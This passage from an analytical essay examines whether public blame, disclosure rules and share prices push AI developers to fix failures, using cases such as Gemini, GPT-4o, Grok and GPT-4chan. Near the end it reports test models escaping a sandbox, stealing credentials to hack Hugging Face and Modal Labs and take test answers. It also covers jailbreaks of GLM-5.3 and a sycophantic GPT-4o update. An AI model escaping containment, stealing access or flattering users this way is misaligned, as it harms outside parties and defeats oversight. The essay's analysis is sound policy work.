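Public protest appeared in only 9% of the incidents, so most failures that reach the press do not cause a backlash. Because Xiao and colleagues counted protests and product changes separately, their totals cannot show how often one led to the other. Their classifier agreed with human reviewers on 87% of the actions they checked, and its errors matter most for rare outcomes such as discontinuation.

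### When everyone knows who is responsible

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked in the AI Incident Database for evidence that companies answer for their failures more often when their role is public knowledge, and did not find it. The formula p × v × L > B suggests they would, because a higher v, the chance that people notice a failure and trace it to the developer, makes reputation a stronger restraint.

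The study examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. The database's editors had tagged reports as responses in only 48 of the incidents. Incidents in which one known organisation had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Those in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with a tagged response.

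Most of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. In one, fake nude images of girls circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. The editors tagged 21 responses to it, which described what parents, the school, police and legislators did. With no company to complain to, people put pressure on public institutions instead.

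The comparison between known and unknown companies is weaker than it appears. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response, which is a public official statement from the developer or deployer. A high response rate for anonymous deepfakes therefore shows that communities mobilized, not that unknown companies behaved better than known ones. The editors also began tagging responses only in 2023, so older incidents were less likely to receive a tag. Xiao and colleagues counted any statement by a responsible party and found statements in half of their incidents.

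These objections leave a narrower finding intact. Companies that everybody could identify, such as Tesla after crashes involving its driver assistance, often faced no recorded demand strong enough to produce a formal answer. Blame costs a company business only if people can identify the company and some of them then refuse to buy from it.

Richards and colleagues also saw tentative signs that organisations get better treatment than individuals when AI systems harm them. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation, but offered only a blog post after its chatbot Tay insulted the public. Two cases are very few, but they are consistent with companies responding to victims who can withhold something from them.

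### What the press leaves out

All these studies begin with incidents that somebody reported, usually in English. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial failures, and volunteers add only some of the resulting stories to a database. The AI Incident Database has many entries on ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, partly because a small group of editors submitted them.

This bias could push the results in either direction. Failures that attract reporters are also the most likely to force a company to act, so the true share of failures followed by a change may be lower than a quarter or a third. But companies also fix faults quietly, and newspapers rarely report these repairs. The counts measure reversal and, to a lesser extent, revision, but they cannot measure deterrence, because an incident database cannot include a model that a company cancelled for fear of a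 scandal.

Calculating how often public pressure fails would also require judging which products should have changed. An apology may be enough when a chatbot loses track of a conversation. The 69% in *RealHarm* includes such cases as well as dangerous ones, so it does not measure how often public pressure should have worked but didn't.

### The harms companies warn investors about

Company filings can provide information about AI harms whether or not each one drew a public response. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Managers who expect a kind of harm to cost the company a lot of money therefore have a legal reason to mention it.

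In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these warnings with what later went wrong. They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings before and after the event.

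Two incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the method. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned about that type of risk in its filings, so the researchers counted the incident as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings included no matching warning before or after the incident, so the researchers counted it as missed.

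Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false output, unreliable systems and security weaknesses. They had done so for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and the concentration of power. Half of all 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed.

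A company that lists more risks will match more incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gap. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. By chance alone, 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society would have had an earlier warning. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The gap also appeared within individual companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

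The pattern resembles the economists' finding that companies lose more when they harm counterparties than when they harm third parties. A faulty product annoys paying customers, who can cancel their contracts, whereas disinformation spreads among a public that has no contract with the company. Fraud falls in between. Filings missed 42% of fraud incidents, although any company might be expected to worry about criminals using its systems. In most of these, someone had misused the system to cheat a stranger, for example with deepfake advertisements on Facebook, so little of the loss reached the company.

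But companies can come to regard harm to strangers as a business risk. Before 2024, their filings missed 85% of the incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped social groups. Since then, they have missed only 3%. The change followed ChatGPT's release and coincided with new European rules and a US executive order, and the researchers could not separate these causes. Filings still miss most harms to society as a whole, with 99% missed before 2024 and 96% afterwards.

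Few companies wrote about particular failures. Only 1% of the incidents led to a revised warning that referred to the incident's technology, product or harm, and companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, similarly found that only seven of 9,821 British annual reports published between 2020 and 2026 mentioned specific past harms caused by AI.

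These studies measure disclosure rather than what failures cost companies. A company may warn of a risk because its lawyers recommend a standard paragraph, or omit a costly risk because it misjudged the cost. When the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to list cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. Amazon and Apple rarely included the relevant warning in their filings even when a failure harmed them, perhaps because no single AI failure is large enough to affect the value of businesses that large.

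The sample also leaves out much of the misuse that worries critics of open-weight releases. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could match, largely because the records often named no company. The sample excludes private companies too, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

### How share prices react

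Share prices come closer to measuring the cost of a failure than disclosures do. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the news reduced the companies' value, with small companies losing more than large ones. This fits the idea that one incident is trivial to a company of Alphabet's size, and suggests that reputation restrains the largest developers least.

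Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, reported a much larger figure, with AI incidents costing companies an average of 21.04% of their share value over a short period. But the study covered only five US companies, so one extreme loss could dominate the average. For example, if one company lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average would also be 21%. The finding is therefore weak evidence of what a typical AI developer should expect.

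Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Problems and Bias*, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the loss in advance, or may regard a company that warned them as better prepared. A smaller fall in the share price on the day of the news does not mean that the incident did less harm, or even that it cost the company less in total.

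Research on cyber incidents gives a reason to be cautious about all such figures. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied incidents reported between 2012 and 2022. On average, the affected companies' shares fell by 0.89% relative to the market. By the usual calculation, the drop was highly statistically significant and implied total losses of $277 billion. After correcting for two statistical biases, the researchers could no longer distinguish the average loss from zero.

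One bias arises because share prices swing more widely than usual around an incident. The other arises because the affected companies resemble one another, so their shares tend to move together and each incident adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 incidents and that the unexplained share movements of any two companies have a correlation of only 0.05. The uncertainty in the average is then larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

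√(1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 2.4

A loss that looked three standard errors from zero would be only about 1.2 from zero, which could easily be chance. AI incidents probably have the same problem, since five companies accounted for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings.

Some losses remained after the correction. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3% of their value, or $1.9 billion, and incidents in the health sector cost 5.2%. Ransomware, which locks a company out of its own files until it pays, had no detectable effect. Customers have a reason to leave a company that exposed their records, and Maréchal and colleagues cite earlier work in which banks lost deposits after breaches and other companies lost sales. An AI developer that leaks its users' conversations may therefore lose more value than one whose model helps a stranger commit fraud.

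None of these share-price figures is a pure reputational penalty, since they also include the fines, lawsuits and repairs that investors expect.

### Google's pause of Gemini's pictures of people

Counts show how often companies change their products, but little about who made them do it. Three well-known reversals between 2024 and 2026, all involving hosted products, provide more detail.

In February 2024 Google added image generation to Gemini. Users soon found that Gemini showed people of various races in historical scenes where this was inaccurate, including pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Screenshots spread on X, where conservatives in particular accused Google of political bias.

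On 21 February Google acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions", in a statement quoted by Richards and colleagues. It defended the general aim of showing a wide range of people but conceded that Gemini was "missing the mark" in these historical images. The next day, without an order from any regulator, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

Richards and colleagues count this statement among only five genuine official responses in the database, and complain that such responses communicated nothing about what the company had learned. That is too harsh on Google, which published a fuller explanation on 23 February. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran search, wrote that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended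 and refused harmless requests.

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% on the following Monday, and commentators blamed Gemini. A year earlier, they had blamed a larger fall on an error by Gemini's predecessor, Bard. One day's movement in one company's shares is weak evidence of what caused it. The fall also came after Google had paused the feature, so it could not have prompted the pause.

Google expected its pause on generating pictures of people to last a few weeks, but it lasted six months. In late August 2024 Google restored the feature with a new image model, at first only for paying subscribers, and still refused to generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. The failure had injured few people, but it offended many, and public pressure led Google to withdraw the feature and then revise it.

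### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and praised foolish business plans. Users posted conversations in which it encouraged someone who had stopped taking medication. Within two days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

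Again, no regulator ordered the change, and the complaints came from OpenAI's own customers. The company only had to withdraw one update rather than the whole product, which was unusually easy because it still had the earlier version and could restore it in about a day.

OpenAI also said that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release. The company released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI promised to add one that did and to let behaviour problems block future launches even when the metrics looked good.

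Pleasing customers does not always protect a developer from backlash. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of its other signals. Users had rewarded individual flattering answers, then condemned the behaviour once they saw the pattern. Many users later protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether. A company that follows its customers' wishes will correct faults they dislike but may keep harmful behaviour they enjoy.

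### Which pressure moved Grok

The third case had much clearer victims and a much slower response. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. X users could call up Grok in a public reply, and in late December 2025 X made it easier to have Grok edit any picture posted there. People began asking it to undress women in photographs or put them in transparent bikinis, and some of the pictures showed children.

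The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The scale is not in doubt, but the totals are approximate because the group extrapolated them from a sample of 20,000 images.

Women whose pictures users had altered complained publicly from the start, and newspapers around the world covered the story in the first days of January. The order of events helps separate the influence of the complaints and press coverage from that of governments.

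| Date | Pressure from governments | What X, xAI or Musk did |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | None of note | X expanded picture editing; Grok complied with users' requests |
| 2 January 2026 | India gave X 72 hours to act; French ministers alerted prosecutors | Musk joked about bikini pictures |
| 3–4 January | | Musk and X warned users that illegal content would have consequences |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator, had demanded an explanation by 9 January | |
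| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline | X limited Grok's picture tools in public replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation | X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for all users |
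| 26 January | The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X | |

For more than a week, public anger produced jokes and a warning to users, but no known restriction on the tool. The first limit came on the day of Ofcom's deadline. It only limited making such pictures on X to paying subscribers, and people could still use Grok's separate app for free. The British government called the change an insult to victims.

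The more serious restriction came five days later, after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation, and within hours of California's announcement. Its terms are further evidence that the law mattered. X said it would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where doing so was illegal. A company that mainly wanted to calm its critics would have had little reason to limit the restriction by country.

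Regulators therefore look like the immediate cause of both limits. Public anger was still relevant, because officials learned of the problem from the same complaints and press reports as everyone else, and ministers had voters to satisfy. Three US senators also tried to act through X's business partners, asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. But anger seems to have worked mainly by prompting officials to act. Investors showed no sign of being deterred. On 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion.

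The three cases are consistent with developers responding more readily to harm to their customers than to harm to strangers. Gemini and GPT-4o annoyed their users, and their developers acted within days. Grok gave its users what they asked for, and the victims were mostly other people. Some victims used X, but leaving it would not have stopped others from altering their pictures. The three companies also differed in temperament and in how much they cared about respectable opinion, so the identity of the victims cannot fully explain their responses.

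The limits also worked imperfectly. Reuters reporters tested Grok in the second half of January, after X had announced them, using photographs of themselves and one another. Grok still produced sexualised pictures in many cases, even after the reporters said that the person shown had not consented. By the time Reuters published the results on 3 February, Indonesia and Malaysia had restored access because of promises from X.

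The scandal had a more lasting effect on European law. The amendments to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, a month before the pictures spread, did not ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Legislators added a ban during negotiations. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) dates the amended law to 27 July. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced that month.

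Allmendinger and colleagues argued that public authorities can make harm to outsiders matter to investors by attaching a fine to it. The maximum fine for practices that the AI Act prohibits is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that offers a nudification app in the European Union now risks that fine even if its customers are satisfied and no newspaper has mentioned the app.

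## Pressure to release more, and developers with little reputation to lose

Developers tend to respond fastest to their own customers and investors, who do not always want caution. A company can lose money and goodwill by falling behind its rivals or withdrawing a model that people enjoy, and it can win praise by publishing weights it can never take back. Some developers have so little to lose from a scandal that public anger barely restrains them.

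### Alphabet's fall after Bard's mistake

On 8 February 2023, two days after Google introduced its chatbot Bard, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. An advertisement for Bard included its false answer that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so years before.

*Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, by Coulter and Bensinger, reported that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9%, with trading at nearly three times its usual volume. It mentioned two causes besides Bard's error: a Google event had failed to impress, and investors worried that the company was losing ground to Microsoft, which had just announced a chatbot for its own search engine.

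The size of the fall suggests that investors were punishing Google for a lost lead rather than for inaccuracy. If so, Google should have hurried rather than tested its chatbot longer before showing it to anyone. A mistake about astronomy could hardly cost a search company $100 billion in sales, but losing its users to a rival might. iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad* reports that Microsoft's shares also rose by about 3% before losing some of the gain, as one would expect if investors thought business would move from Google to Microsoft.

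The two explanations overlap, though, because investors may have taken the mistake as a sign that Google was behind and had rushed out an inferior product. Either way, Google's managers could reasonably have concluded that being late would hurt them more than being wrong. When investors punish delay, they raise B, the gain from releasing now, in the formula p × v × L > B.

### The protest over GPT-4o

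On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o. That spring, OpenAI had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Many users disliked GPT-5's tone and wanted the warmer GPT-4o back.

The Hans India's *OpenAI Revives GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash, Restores Choice for Plus Users* reports that OpenAI reinstated GPT-4o for paying customers after a day, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates Altman's announcement to Tuesday, 12 August. Altman had posted about the change over the weekend, so OpenAI may have promised it before everyone had access. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes a post in which he admitted that the company "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about what they liked in GPT-4o.

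OpenAI had not presented the replacement of GPT-4o as a safety measure, so customers were not simply punishing caution. But some users had become attached to this people-pleasing model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Subscribers, who could pressure OpenAI by cancelling, wanted to keep a model with a trait that could harm them. Users of Stable Diffusion had also rejected a new version, but they could keep the old weights, while GPT-4o users needed OpenAI to reverse its decision.

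OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move their work, such as brainstorming, to another model. TechRadar reported renewed anger, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users trying to make substitutes. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT anyway, but left it in its API for the time being.

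By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could have been several hundred thousand people, but they were a tiny part of OpenAI's business. OpenAI also believed that its newer models had gained many of the qualities people liked in GPT-4o. OpenAI gave in to complaints in August but not in February, as a company would if it weighed complaints by how much revenue the complaining users brought in.

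### Praise for open models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, called this a "brutal" irony for OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their best models closed.

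Asked on Reddit on 31 January about releasing weights, Altman answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025). In the same session he said he expected OpenAI to keep a smaller lead than in earlier years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

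OpenAI probably had other motives besides embarrassment. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as competitors caught up. Meta had already shown with Llama 2 that publishing weights could win praise and business partners.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 after two delays. In June, Altman postponed the release because of an unexpected research result. In July he postponed it again, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out.

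OpenAI also published a test of what a wrongdoer might do with the larger model. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it added only a little to what people could already do with other open models.

Admiration for R1 gave OpenAI a reason to publish weights, and it had a reason to test them first because it could be blamed for an irreversible mistake. But OpenAI argued that the release was safe partly by comparing its models with ones that were already public. Each open release by a less careful developer makes the next release easier to defend this way.

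Openness has political support too. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated banning open weights that summer and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open software and welcomed the decision.

### Who has a reputation to lose

A consumer company such as Google has a lot to lose from a scandal. Almost everyone knows its name, its shares trade publicly, and people who stop trusting its chatbot may start to doubt its search engine.

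A start-up has fewer customers to offend and may need publicity more than respectability. Stability AI still attracted investors after Representative Eshoo's letter to the White House. If the attention brings in more business than the blame drives away, L in the formula becomes negative. Suppose a scandal would cost a start-up $2 million in cancelled contracts but attract users and investors worth $5 million. L is then −$3 million, and the start-up is better off releasing the model however likely it is to fail. A higher chance of blame (v), which normally encourages caution, then makes the release more attractive.

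Critics have little influence over a laboratory whose main customers live in another country. If a Chinese company earns its money at home, Americans who are angry with it have few purchases to withhold. American businesses that run its open weights on their own machines may pay it nothing. These businesses also have good reasons to keep using the models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an executive at the software company Mozilla said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

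A developer with little reputation to lose may still be cautious. When Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, after the date it had announced.

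The two-week delay did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They published these results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI.

### GPT-4chan

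An individual may have no customers, employees or investors. On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who explains papers on YouTube, released a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. He had made it by further training GPT-J, an existing open-weight model, on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism and antisemitism. He then let bots run by the model post on the board without revealing that they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, as the online magazine The Gradient recounts. Kilcher also put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

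In *Decision to Post*, on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer accepted that someone might train such a model for research but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, wrote there that no ethics board would have approved the experiment and that researchers should have to apply for access to the model. Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm that people could not do just as well with models already available.

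Hugging Face at first kept the model up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought the model might help researchers study toxic language and the weaknesses of existing tests. The company had turned off the tool for trying the model on the site, and Kilcher had posted warnings. As criticism continued, Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting access and soon afterwards disabled downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. One user put a copy on the Internet Archive and posted the link in the same discussion.

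The pressure therefore worked much better on the host, which had a business and a reputation among researchers to protect, than on Kilcher. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement condemning him later that month. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google, also opposed the unrestricted release but thought a mass letter against one person "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* reports.

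Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student, argued in The Gradient that Kilcher had expected the outrage and that it had clearly benefited him as a YouTuber. The video became Kilcher's fifth most viewed, although he earned no advertising money from it. His career in AI continued, and his Hugging Face profile lists a 2023 paper from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse for criticizing Kilcher, who condemned the abuse.

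Kurenkov compared Kilcher's demand for proof of harm to publishing a kit for spreading malware and pointing out a few days later that nobody had been hurt yet. That is a fair answer, but Kilcher was probably right that the model added little to what a skilled programmer could do. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were already public.

### When the least exposed developer decides

If several developers can release similar models, the one with the least to lose determines what the public can get. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers would each gain $10 million from a release, and that each has a 50% chance of a failure the public would blame on it. The scandal would cost four of them $100 million each and the fifth $1 million. The four don't release their models because each expects to lose $50 million, which is more than the gain. The fifth expects to lose only $500,000, so it releases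 its model. Doubling the penalty for the other four would not change what people can download, and their absence may bring the fifth more users.

Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, whoever most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it. Something similar can happen even when developers agree about the benefits, if blame would hurt some of them much less than others.

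This argument depends on the models being similar, and the most capable ones usually are not. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and open models take months to match it. Pressure on the leading companies can therefore still delay the spread of a dangerous ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have comparable models without safeguards.

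AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models trail in general ability by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

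| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open model | 177 days |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI used different tests and assessed the newer GLM-5.3, so its later figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

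The true gap may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* put it at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because some developers train their models with the public tests in mind. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a leading company holds back its best model, open models seem to catch up with the released ones even when they are no closer to the strongest model.

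The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had similar models. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models have advanced too fast for such limits to matter. That conclusion is too strong if defenders fixed many of those vulnerabilities in the meantime.

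However, a fix protects people only once they receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so anyone could study a fix while users' browsers still had the flaw.

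## Whether reputation can restrain catastrophic risk

Closed models lead open ones by a few months, but that lead protects people only if the leading developers are careful. There is a strong argument that fear of blame gives them little reason to be careful about catastrophic harm in particular. Catastrophes are so rare that a careless developer will usually look safe. If one happens, investigators may be unable to trace it to a model whose weights anyone could download. Most victims will have no dealings with the developer, and the developer cannot lose more than the company is worth. Punishing the developer afterwards also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

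### Years without an accident

Customers soon find out that a restaurant serves bad food, but they cannot learn a developer's risk of causing a rare catastrophe in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all developers are careful and run a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe with each release, while the other half are careless and run a 1 in 1,000 chance. A careless developer would still have a 98% chance of making 20 releases without a catastrophe. Someone who knew these figures and saw a developer make 20 harmless releases would put the chance that it was careless at 49.5%, barely below the initial 50%.

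Shapiro's formula leads to the same conclusion. If buyers had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing poor quality in each period, the $2 premium in the earlier example would have to rise to $2,000, on a product that costs $100 to make.

The developer's own managers have the same problem. If they skip a test and nothing goes wrong, they may decide the test was unnecessary.

The usual reply is that disasters have precursors. OpenAI had one in July 2026, while testing the hacking ability of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the models broke out of their closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and took the answers to the test. They also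 hacked into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Sam Altman said the breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called recent misbehaviour by AI models a "warning shot to us all".

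The breach therefore supports the reply. No one has reported much lasting damage, and the developer responded. But the public could easily have never heard of it. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. Few victims are equipped to do that. If a model helped someone with one step in making a pathogen, there would be no break-in to notice. Near misses are more likely to give warning of models that escape control than of people who quietly misuse them.

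It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's response came from fear for its reputation. Losing control of two models would alarm engineers even without press coverage. The breach did not test a release decision either, since OpenAI said it involved no model planned for upcoming release. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI promises, in its own policy, to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote.

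### Finding the model behind a disaster

Harm is hardest to trace to a developer when the model's weights are open, because the developer has no record of how people use the model and an attacker may have changed it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that people with enough skill and computing power can train a downloaded model further to give it dangerous abilities, without any oversight. The developer may therefore never have tested the version the attacker used. Even if investigators identified the original weights, the developer could argue that the attacker had added the dangerous abilities.

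On the other hand, governments would put far more effort into investigating a mass killing than police put into investigating a fake nude picture. They could seize the attackers' computers and might find the model on them. Thorn established that many child abusers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though they ran it privately and had often modified it.

People might also blame someone without waiting for proof. If they knew only that the attackers had used an open model, they might turn against every company that publishes weights. Fear of that backlash would give each company only a weak incentive to be careful, because the public would punish careful and careless developers alike.

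In the formula p × v × L > B, v is probably well above zero but well below one for an open-weight catastrophe. The sceptics are right that a value below one weakens deterrence, but would be wrong to assume that nobody would ever find the source.

### Employees acting for strangers

The pollution studies suggest that companies lose little trust when they harm people with whom they have no dealings. A very large disaster would differ in that its victims would include many of the developer's customers, employees and shareholders. That argument is good for a global pandemic but weaker for an attack on a single city, especially one in a country where the developer sells nothing.

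A better reply is that some counterparties, especially employees, care about strangers, and a developer may find its employees hard to replace. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

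The list had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy the GitHub user akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,224 the next day, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which also reproduces a count of signatories at each company.

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
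| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough estimates, since LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable record of who works at a company, but they understate the signatories' influence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it.

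The signatures are good evidence that people inside these companies worry about harm to everyone else, and it is hard to find anything similar among the employees of polluters. They are much weaker evidence that these people can restrain their employers. The signatories made no demands of their employers, and one company's chief executive was among them. They neither asked any company to slow down nor threatened to resign, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of those he had spoken to did not want a pause. Google's staff, by contrast, wanted their employer to drop a contract when they protested against Project Maven.

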